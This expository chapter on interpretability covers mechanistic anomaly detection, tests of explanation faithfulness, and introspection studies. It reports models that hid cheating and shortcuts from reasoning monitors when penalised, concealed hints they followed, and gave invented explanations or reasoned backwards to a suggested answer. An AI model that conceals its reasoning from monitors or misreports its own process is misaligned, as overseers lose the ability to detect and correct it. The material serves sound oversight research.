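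Deciding which inputs to exclude is harder for language models. If we fix only "capital" and "Mozambique" in the prompt "The capital of Mozambique is", the other words could change to give "Largest capital outside Mozambique is", for which "Maputo" would be wrong. For a model that understands both prompts, a sufficient reason would therefore have to include more than those two words. If we also allow meaningless strings of words, the smallest sufficient reason might be the whole prompt.

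Exact answers are more useful as evidence that a model lacks knowledge than as evidence that it has it. A program that prints "Maputo" in reply to everything has an empty sufficient reason, because no change to the prompt alters its output. If a model's answer depends on "Mozambique" but not on "capital", the model would also answer "Maputo" when asked for the country's currency. But a model can pass such tests and still be wrong. A model that answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia also has a minimum sufficient reason.

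The same is true of KataGo's mistakes. In a position from the cyclic attack, an exact query might return 40 points on the board that together guarantee a high estimate of KataGo's chance of winning. Someone would still have to notice that the stones on those points form a ring that KataGo is about to lose.

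## Explanations of a network's internal mechanism

A **mechanistic explanation** goes further than a circuit query by describing how a network's weights and internal computation produce a behaviour. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, where Paul Christiano and his colleagues had been studying how to elicit latent knowledge, began looking for such explanations. They hoped to detect when a model was doing something dangerous without first working out what it knew.

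### The normal reason for a prediction

In the earlier example of the diamond in the vault, people wanted a reporter that would honestly tell them whether the diamond was still there. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano asked instead why the predictor expects the cameras to show a diamond. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge.) The plan has three steps:

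1. Collect trusted cases, in which the cameras show the diamond because it really is in the vault.
2. Find an explanation of why the predictor, with the weights it has, predicts those images. This is the normal reason.
3. When the predictor expects a new plan to leave the diamond on camera, test whether the normal reason still applies.

Suppose the normal reason is that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that stays the same between frames. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture does not change, but the normal reason no longer explains it, because the picture now depends on the robber having copied the diamond's appearance. The normal reason would also fail to explain the picture if someone fed the cameras a false image, because they would no longer pick up light from the diamond.

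Even an atom-for-atom replica of the diamond would count as abnormal. The atoms usually stay in place because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, whereas the robber caused a huge disturbance that happened to end in the same arrangement. Christiano suggested that if the diamond keeps appearing for the normal reason, we can define stealing so that whatever the robber did does not count as stealing it.

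The general plan is to take some property f(x) of the model's output on input x, such as whether the model predicts that the diamond will look safe, and average it over the trusted cases to get E[f]. The aim is to determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] for a new input x* comes from the reasons that explain the variation in the trusted cases. Christiano called this **mechanistic anomaly detection**. Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which flags unusual inputs, it flags unusual processing, which an ordinary-looking input can also cause.

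The method could also help determine what a language model knows. Suppose a model writes a story in which a character wrongly says that the capital of Mozambique is Beira. The model may not know the capital, or it may be portraying a character who doesn't. Christiano proposed distinctions like this as test problems. Given many cases in which a model's ignorance causes the wrong answer, a good method should detect when a wrong answer has a different cause.

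Christiano admitted that the Center did not yet have an "adequate notion" of explanation. He thought requiring a proof would be too much, because he did not expect anyone to prove that the weights of a complicated predictor make diamonds persist over time. He named heuristic arguments and causal scrubbing as possible substitutes.

### Presuming independence

A **heuristic argument** estimates a quantity by treating its parts as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Suppose a small network has three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Unit A is active if x₁ or x₂ is 1, unit B is active if x₂ or x₃ is 1, and the network outputs 1 if both units are active. Each unit is active three quarters of the time. If we presume that they are independent, the network should output 1 with probability

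3/4 × 3/4 = 0.5625

Someone then points out that both units depend on x₂. When x₂ is 1, both are active. When it is 0, they are both active only if x₁ and x₃ are both 1, which happens a quarter of the time. The revised estimate is

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.625

This is the correct value, and it is higher than the first estimate because of the shared input. In a large network nobody could list every connection, so this kind of argument would always be open to revision.

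The Alignment Research Center wants to avoid running the network on many inputs and counting, though that would be easier. According to its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a model that intends to misbehave later may behave well in every test, so a mechanistic estimate must never rely on the assumption that unseen cases resemble the ones already seen.

The post illustrates the rule by estimating how many whole numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find that 520 do. Sampling would give an estimate of 52 per cent. A mechanistic estimate presumes that half of all the numbers do, each independently of the others. The 1,000 results then provide no information about the rest, so the estimate rises only to about 50.000002 per cent. If the presumption were badly wrong, the Center would expect there to be a reason that someone could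 add to the argument.

### Swapping activations

Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, developed **causal scrubbing**, which tests a hypothesis about which parts of a network matter for a behaviour and what each part responds to. A researcher replaces the network's activations with ones from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before. For example, if a unit in KataGo responds only to whether a group has two eyes, its activation on one board with a two-eyed group should work equally well on another such board.

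**Causal abstraction** compares the network with a simpler algorithm. Under the definition paraphrased in *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), each variable in the algorithm must correspond to its own part of the network, and changing the variable must correspond systematically to changing that part.

Suppose a network has learned the earlier rule that a group of Black's stones is safe if it has two eyes, or if it can join a safe group and Black moves next. A researcher thinks that the network first works out whether Black can rescue the group by joining it to another this turn, and that a certain unit stores the result. The test goes as follows:

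1. Run the network on a group that lacks two eyes and could join a safe group, with White to move. The output should be "unsafe".
2. Run it on the same group with Black to move, and record the unit's activation.
3. Repeat the first run with the recorded activation in place of the unit's own. The algorithm would now output "safe", because it has been told that Black can rescue the group, so the network should too.

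With eight possible inputs, there are 64 ways to choose one for the main run and one to take the activation from. If the network agrees with the algorithm in 60 of them, its **interchange intervention accuracy** is 60/64, or about 0.94.

The result depends on how the researcher translates activations into the algorithm's variables. Most researchers allow only simple, linear translations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without such a limit, and under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm. A sufficiently complicated translation can itself perform the computation that the researcher credits to the network, so Christiano's warning about ascriptions that do the "hard work" themselves applies here too. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complicated a translation may be.

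### Obstacles to the Center's plan

David Matolcsi, who used to work at the Center, explained in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* why the plan had not produced an algorithm. One obstacle is that harmless events can also be new. Suppose a robber tries to steal the diamond with a swarm of nanobots, and the AI system guarding the vault builds its own swarm and shoots them down. The diamond falls back into place and stays on camera. If nanobots never appeared in the trusted cases, it is hard to say whether the diamond is still there for the normal reason. Matolcsi feared false alarms whenever a robber brought a slightly unusual drill, while his former colleagues expected them only in stranger cases.

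The Center's proposed solution relies on half-finished tampering leaving inconsistent evidence. If the system fools two cameras and we delete the action that fools one of them, the predictor should expect one camera to show the diamond and the other an empty pedestal. Deleting half of an honest defence might let the robber take the diamond, but the cameras would still agree.

Matolcsi thought this was clever but saw several ways it could fail. If the robber is also tampering with the cameras, deleting half of an honest defence leaves some cameras protected and others not, which makes the honest system look dishonest. A dishonest system could also hire people to do all the tampering, and deleting that one action would leave no inconsistency.

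Another problem is that a system may misbehave for the same reason it used to behave well. If it always does whatever will gain it power in the long run, it might protect the diamond during training and steal it later. A broad description of the normal reason would also cover the theft, so the theft would raise no alarm, but a narrower description would cause more false alarms.

The Center often studied a simpler problem to avoid arguments about what counts as an anomaly. The problem involves two models, one slow and trusted, the other fast and possibly dishonest. An anomaly is any case in which the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give. Matolcsi doubted that this would help. The slow model could be a program that finds the best chess move by searching every line of play, and the fast model could be an ordinary strong chess program. The two often choose the same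 move, but he could not imagine matching the fast program's activations to steps in the search. The same would be true of KataGo and an exhaustive analysis of Go.

A reply in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that similar doubts might have applied to training. A network has too few weights to memorise separately that apples fall, that pears fall and so on, and someone might have asked how training could replace such facts with a theory at the right point. Yet training does find compact theories, so a search for explanations might too.

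### The programme in 2025 and 2026

The Center has since turned to an easier case, networks with random rather than trained weights. Its **matching sampling principle** is the conjecture that, for any network design, some mechanistic method estimates the network's average behaviour at least as well as sampling does, when we average over random weights. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal mechanisms.

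The Center has a method of this kind for simple layered networks with random inputs. It calculates statistics of the activations, such as their averages and how much they vary, one layer at a time, and is more efficient than sampling. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure that random networks lack. According to the Center's 2026 post, its researchers do not fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding such structure and using it to improve an estimate.

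They also expect to have to watch a network during training. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except what it outputs. If someone did this to a network's weights, studying the finished network would be hopeless.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is now mostly "on the back burner". The same post says that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and its author could not begin to say how it would work, although many colleagues remain hopeful.

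Christiano became the Center's executive director again in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he describes its work as two bets. The first is that everything a computer does has a good explanation. He thinks this very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually understood nearly all the surprising results of their calculations. The second is that finding explanations for networks is not much harder than training them, and he gives this less than an even chance. He gives the Center about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

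### Tests on "quirky" models

Other researchers have tried simpler forms of anomaly detection. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to use different reasoning for different people. The models were supposed to answer correctly if the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and follow a faulty rule of thumb if it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer too.

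An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by flagging questions that lacked the name "Alice". Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names of each kind. They built detectors from the models' activations on easy questions with four of the Alice-type names, then tested the detectors on hard questions with 12 other names of each kind. A typical detector measured how far the activations were from their average on the easy questions, allowing for how much they normally varied.

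The score is the probability that a detector rates a random Bob-type case as more anomalous than a random Alice-type case, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best detectors that used only the trusted questions averaged 0.85 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama. Detectors that could also use the unlabelled test questions reached 0.94 and 0.79. The averages hide large differences between tasks, as these mean scores across detectors show:

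| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Whether a text is positive or negative | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama had learned to treat the two kinds of name differently in both of the last two tasks, so its low scores on them are not due to a failure of training. But the population task was unusually difficult, because the correct answers changed from all "true" in easy questions to all "false" in hard ones.

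The most interesting result is that Mistral's best detector still scored 0.93 on questions where the correct method and the faulty rule give the same answer, so nobody could tell the two apart by marking the answers. The detector may have identified right answers that Mistral reached for the wrong reason. However, all the names had appeared in the models' training, so it may have picked up only that Mistral recognised a Bob-type name, whether or not Mistral then used the faulty rule.

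These detectors also contain only a statistical description of normal activations, which is not an explanation in Christiano's sense. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports on detectors that come a little closer to such an explanation, because they estimate how much each part of a model affects its answer. They did not consistently outperform detectors that used only activations.

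### Many mechanisms for one small network

A network may have more than one explanation that passes every test, although Christiano's plan refers to "the" normal reason. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for all such explanations in a network with two hidden layers of three units. They had trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another way, which gives the same outputs through different intermediate steps, is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

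Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits that compute XOR perfectly without the rest of the network, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logical operation such as "and" or "or", and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 altogether. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and used activation swaps to look for each one in the network. Both algorithms matched perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network's activations.

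The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond about four did not reduce it further. The team also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

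One response is that a network doesn't need a single explanation. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which assume different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Explanations of a network could likewise coexist if they all help people predict and control it. However, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that explanations which fit the available data equally well can disagree about new data. That would defeat the purpose in the vault example, because two explanations might fit every trusted case but only one might flag a fake diamond.

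Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one candidate, and they questioned dismissing a completely different explanation just because it uses one more unit. They preferred stricter tests, such as requiring a justification for leaving parts of the network out of an explanation.

Large networks may also have fewer rival explanations, because they have to use their weights more efficiently. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility but think anyone who believes it should show why. Rival explanations have already come up in ordinary research. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two teams that studied the same model and published contradictory explanations that each seemed valid. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) goes further and argues that evidence from circuits does not hold up when researchers make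 reasonable changes to their analysis.

### Conditions for a good explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation:

- **Model-level:** it explains the network rather than a larger system that contains it. It could explain KataGo's estimate of who will win, but not a move that also depends on the search.
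- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist in the network, not just to ideas that help people predict it.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** it goes from cause to effect step by step, with no gaps.
- **Falsifiable:** it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the activations at each layer. The two algorithms for XOR are equally behaviourally faithful but may differ in explanatory faithfulness.

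Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that each network has one ideal explanation for researchers to find. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they were not roughly true. In their version, an explanation that predicts a network's activations at every layer, even after researchers intervene, would be wrong only by a remarkable coincidence. The argument is weaker for small networks, where Méloux and colleagues found thousands of successful explanations, most of them incompatible. But many of those explanations ignore part of the network, so they might not predict the activations at every layer and after interventions.

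To choose between valid explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend several virtues, including being hard to vary. An explanation E has this virtue if no small change to it improves the score

log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k(E) measures how complicated the explanation is. For example, we could patch the claim that KataGo recognises when a surrounded group is in danger by adding "except in large rings". If the patch adds 10 bits to the explanation and makes the observed games 2³ times as probable, the score falls by 7 (using logarithms to base 2), so the patch is not worth adding. If it makes them 2³⁰ times as probable, the score rises by 20, and the original explanation was not good enough.

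They consider **compact proofs** a promising way to compare explanations. A researcher turns an explanation into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for the network. A good explanation should lead to a proof that takes little computation and guarantees an accuracy close to the true one. Running the network on every possible input also proves its accuracy, but the calculation is long because it uses no understanding of how the network works. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

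All of this assumes that people can understand the concepts a network uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption "explanatory optimism" and offer no argument for it. If KataGo relies on patterns that no player could learn to recognise, a correct explanation of its play might be of no use to anyone.

### Explaining the network and explaining the world

A complete account of KataGo's mechanism would explain why it evaluates White as winning, but not necessarily why White is winning. In *Digging deeper with deep learning*, the philosopher Claus Beisbart examines this second kind of explanation using networks that forecast the weather from measurements such as temperature. We can write a network's forecast as the conclusion of an argument: the measurements are correct, the weather changes in the way the network calculates, and so the forecast is correct. The second premise doesn't include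 a law of nature or a cause, so the argument predicts a storm without explaining it.

The premise may break down into smaller assumptions that do include a law or a cause. Beisbart says that the network contains an explanation if it does. But scientists who have only trained the network and used it successfully cannot tell whether the premise breaks down this way, so they have no grounds for accepting the explanation even if the network contains one.

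An apparent exception is a network that learned the orbits of the planets, in which researchers found Newton's law of gravitation. But they had designed the network to represent forces between pairs of bodies and had built in two of Newton's other laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". He adds that finding numbers equal to the gravitational forces does not show that the network had recognised them as forces.

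### Whether a mechanism reveals knowledge

A correct account of a model's mechanism can still settle questions about knowledge that the model's answers alone cannot, such as whether it names Maputo as the capital of Mozambique by skill or by luck, in Sosa's sense. Suppose researchers replace the activations that represent Mozambique with ones that represent Australia. The answer "Canberra" would then suggest that the model recalls capitals, while "Sydney" would suggest that it names the city mentioned most often.

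But the experiment works only because researchers already know which activations represent which country. If a predictor represents the vault only as atoms, researchers could correctly explain every step without ever mentioning a diamond, and the problem of mismatched ontologies would remain.

The Center's proposed method is meant to avoid this difficulty by checking only whether the normal reason still applies. If the method works, an alarm would give the vault's owner good grounds to reject a plan, but the owner could not tell from the alarm whether a thief had taken the diamond or the guard's nanobots had saved it.

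## Whether models explain themselves accurately

Tracing a model's mechanism can take researchers hours, even for a short prompt. Most people who want to know why a language model gave an answer ask the model instead, because it produces an explanation in seconds.

Judging a model's knowledge by such explanations can go wrong in three ways. Some models can do things they cannot explain. KataGo, the extreme case, produces no language, so anyone who relied on its explanations would conclude that it knew nothing about Go. A model may also explain its behaviour falsely, which leads people to credit it with a method it doesn't use. Or it may explain a concept correctly but fail to apply it, so that it seems to know more than it does.

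### The counterfactual test

Researchers can rarely check directly whether an explanation is faithful to the process that produced the output. But a faithful explanation should help readers predict what the model will do on altered inputs, called **counterfactuals**, so researchers often test that instead.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a score. One language model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the observer, sees the question, the answer and a slightly altered question, and predicts how the first model will answer the altered one. The observer does this once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and A₁ the share with it, then

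normalised simulatability gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A score of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means that they didn't help, and a negative score means that they misled the observer.

Suppose a model judges that a 45-year-old man with chest pain does not have heart disease, and explains that he is too young for it to be likely. We then ask the model about 20 other patients who differ from him in age, cholesterol or both. Without the explanation, the observer predicts the same verdict for similar patients and is right about 14 of the 20. With the explanation, the observer predicts a different verdict for the older patients and is right about 17. The score is (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.5. If the model had relied on cholesterol instead, the explanation would have led the observer to expect different verdicts for the wrong patients, and the score could have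 been negative.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped on average, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37. The average score across models was 0.43 for questions about diabetes and 0.06 for moral dilemmas.

No explanation can earn a perfect score if the model sometimes answers the same question differently. Mayne and colleagues estimated that an observer who knew Qwen3-32B's usual answers would score 0.78. The model's explanations scored 0.36, so inconsistency accounts for only about a third of the shortfall from a perfect score.

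Depending on the model, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and explained that it would avoid active measures because the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men, although the rule it had given would have kept it going straight.

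Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had models write the counterfactuals themselves. In one task, a model judged whether a film review was positive or negative, changed as little of the text as possible to reverse its verdict, and judged the new version. If the verdict stayed the same, the model had been wrong about what would change it. Among ten models from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. But success may require little self-knowledge, since anyone can guess that changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" will reverse a verdict on a review. Mayne and colleagues found that size clearly helped only among the smaller open models.

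The counterfactual test also cannot distinguish between methods that produce the same answers. If a program adds perfectly, the explanation "it adds the units, carries the one and adds the tens" correctly predicts every answer, whatever method the program uses. Someone has to examine the program's internal workings to find out whether the explanation is faithful.

### How Claude adds two numbers

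Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated that the sum was near 92. Another part used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together, these two results gave 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers had traced a different one. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic during training. If so, the two skills were unconnected. Claude could add without being able to explain how, and it gave a false explanation instead of saying that it couldn't explain.

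The tracing method captures only part of the computation, so Claude may have done some carrying that the researchers missed. It might also have taken the question as a request for a method a reader could follow. But it said it had taken these steps itself, so its reply was still a claim about its own computation.

Other explanations from the same model were accurate. Asked for the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote out its reasoning, and the trace showed it computing the square root of 64 as an intermediate step. It could not work out the cosine of 23,423 in the same way. The last step of that problem was to multiply the cosine by 5, so when the user suggested a final answer of 4, Claude worked backwards and reported a cosine of about 0.8, although its written reasoning looked like a calculation that led to the answer. When the researchers suggested a different answer, Claude changed its reasoning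 to reach it, but its square root stayed the same whatever they suggested.

The researchers also asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Claude's activations represented Texas before it answered "Austin", and when they replaced this representation with one of California, it answered "Sacramento". Los Angeles is much more famous than Sacramento, so the answer suggests that the model recalls the capital rather than the most famous city, as in the proposed swap of Mozambique for Australia. If Claude explained that it had identified the state and then recalled its capital, the explanation would be mostly faithful, but it would leave out a direct link between Dallas and Austin that also contributed to the answer.

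### Hints that models do not mention

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can test whether this reasoning is faithful without tracing the model's internal computation. Suppose a model correctly chooses Maputo from a list of four cities. We ask again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is Beira, and the model switches to Beira. The professor's opinion presumably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should mention it.

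Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had followed only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity.

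Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. The models switched to the suggested wrong answer in 10,276 cases with a written hint, and acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with size. It also depended on the hint:

| What the hint claims | Cases in which the model followed it | Share acknowledged |
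|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A tag attached to the question lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models were more likely to disclose cheating than deferring to an expert or to their own earlier answer. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6 per cent of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Perhaps models mention hints that look suspicious, whether or not those hints had much influence.

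DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 per cent of hints in Young's test, almost twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model. The rate for the professor hints varied greatly with the definition. It was 97.3 per cent under a method that began by searching for phrases such as "the professor said", but 53.9 per cent when a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. This is probably because the models' reasoning often mentioned the professor without indicating that the professor had changed the answer.

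People who see only the final answer learn even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined the reasoning and the answer separately in 10,506 cases where these models followed a hint. In 11.8 per cent of cases, neither mentioned the hint. More than half the time, someone who read only the answer would have missed the hint's influence. In an extreme case, a keyword count found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93 per cent of the time but never in its answer.

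Some explanations that leave out the hint may still be accurate, because a model can switch to the suggested answer for an unrelated reason and the test counts every switch. A bigger problem is that the test works only on models that follow bad hints. Mayne and colleagues point out that better models follow them less often, which leaves fewer cases to judge. Their test avoids this problem because any model should change some of its answers when the facts of a case change.

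### Penalties on written reasoning

Google does not use the obvious remedy, which is to penalise models in training for reasoning that people dislike. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example of why, describing a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning too. Openly discussed shortcuts then fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

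A model can avoid such a penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it. If the penalty depends only on the text, training does not favor the honest option. Training can produce a human simulator in the same way. Judging Google's model by its reasoning alone would have overstated its improvement.

OpenAI researchers had also produced the same effect on purpose, so the evidence is not limited to one accident. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to keep the plans out of its reasoning and still cheated often.

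A model's reasoning may not stay informative even if it is left alone. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Changing the prompt can make explanations look better without making them more accurate. In one version of their experiment, Kalyvas and colleagues told models to identify the key evidence for a verdict before editing the text. This made the edits smaller and more likely to change words that people had marked as important, but less likely to reverse the verdict. Judging the explanations by their resemblance to human ones would therefore have favored the less faithful set.

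These results weaken the case for using a model's explanations as a proxy, because a model under pressure to give acceptable explanations may learn to produce them regardless of what it actually does.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Besides giving false explanations of what it did, a model can correctly explain a concept that it is unable to use. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* measures this with 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. Even when their definitions were correct, they misclassified more than a quarter of the examples, while random guessing would have misclassified half. They also failed about 40 per cent of the time when asked to write or edit an example.

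Teachers can rely on definitions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A pupil who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will give the wrong definition and write bad haikus for the same reason. The paper calls a set of questions a **keystone** if nobody could answer all of them correctly while misunderstanding the concept. In symbols, let f* be the correct interpretation of a concept and F the set of interpretations that people might have. Then S is a keystone if

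f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S implies f = f*, for every f in F

A model may have an interpretation outside F, in which case the questions that work for people prove nothing about it. Models that passed a longer test, which added classification questions to the definition, did only modestly better on further examples.

Some models also contradicted themselves. The researchers asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate conversation which of the two the text was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time and OpenAI's o3-mini less than 2 per cent. Guessing would produce contradictions 50 per cent of the time.

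None of the models is newer than early 2025, so these error rates are probably weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The claim that people would do better is the researchers' own judgement, based on examples of the mistakes. But the argument about keystones does not depend on the error rates. Before we accept a model's definition of a living group in Go as evidence that it can recognise one, someone has to show that the two abilities occur together in that model.

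### Accurate self-reports

Some reports models give about themselves are accurate, including reports they could not have copied from human writing. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to choose risky options in economic decisions, using examples that never described the choices as risky. When asked about its attitude to risk, the trained model called itself bold. Models they trained to write insecure code also reported that their code was insecure.

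A model could give such reports without examining itself. If training gives a model a bold character, that character might produce both its risky choices and its description of itself. The description would still meet the proxy's only requirement, which is accuracy.

Reports about precise numbers are harder to explain this way. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose between options such as flats, using randomly chosen weights for features such as natural light and quiet. The models could then report roughly how much weight they gave each feature. Further training in making such reports made them more accurate, even for other kinds of decision.

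Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model has an advantage over outsiders in explaining itself. They replaced its explanations with ones written by models from other families that had given the same answer. The original explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher across all five families, even when the outside model was stronger. Part of the advantage could come from models seeing their own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models also had an advantage, and they don't write out reasoning before answering.

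The most direct evidence comes from changing what is inside a model and asking it what it notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models:

1. Find the pattern of activations that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters.
2. Tell the model that researchers may insert a concept into its activations.
3. Add the pattern while the model is processing something unrelated.
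4. Ask whether it notices an inserted concept and, if so, what it is.

Researchers cannot tell real introspection from invention in ordinary conversation, but here the researcher knows the right answer. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time with the best settings. It sometimes did so before it had written anything related to the concept, so in those cases it was not simply reading its own output.

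In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers put an out-of-place word into Claude's reply and asked whether it had meant to write it. Claude usually said it was an accident. When they also inserted the word's concept into its earlier activations, Claude more often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for it. The experiment is evidence that Claude used its earlier activations to decide whether it had intended the word, but also that it invented the reason.

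Large open-weight models can also detect that a concept has been inserted, often without being able to identify it. When they guess wrongly, they tend to name something common and concrete, such as an apple. A model's report that something has changed may therefore be reliable even when its description of the change is not.

Reports about whether a model knows something have a similar weakness. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer questions about people by default, unless activations that represent a familiar name suppress this response. It said that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declined to name a sport for the unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially activated the signal for a known answer, Claude claimed that Batkin plays chess. Claude can also make up an answer without this intervention if it recognises a name but knows nothing else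 about the person. Its willingness to answer is therefore stronger evidence that it recognises the name than that it knows the answer.

### Models trained to explain activations

Researchers can also train models to report on activations, much as Christiano, Cotra and Xu proposed to train a reporter. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used existing methods for studying networks to produce tens of thousands of explanations, then trained language models to give the same explanations in words. The models learned to explain cases they had not seen, and generally explained their own computations better than another model could, even a more capable one.

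Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2026) trained a more general explainer in *Activation Oracles*. It takes a model's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. The explainer had never trained on activations from a model into which other researchers had trained particular facts or harmful tendencies. It could still recover these facts and tendencies when they did not appear in the text the model was processing.

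Training an explainer could help with models that cannot or will not explain themselves, but the explainer needs correct explanations to learn from. If these come from another method, the explainer may learn that method's mistakes, and if they come from people, it may become another human simulator.

### Human self-explanation

People often explain themselves wrongly too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it might have affected their choice, nearly all said no.

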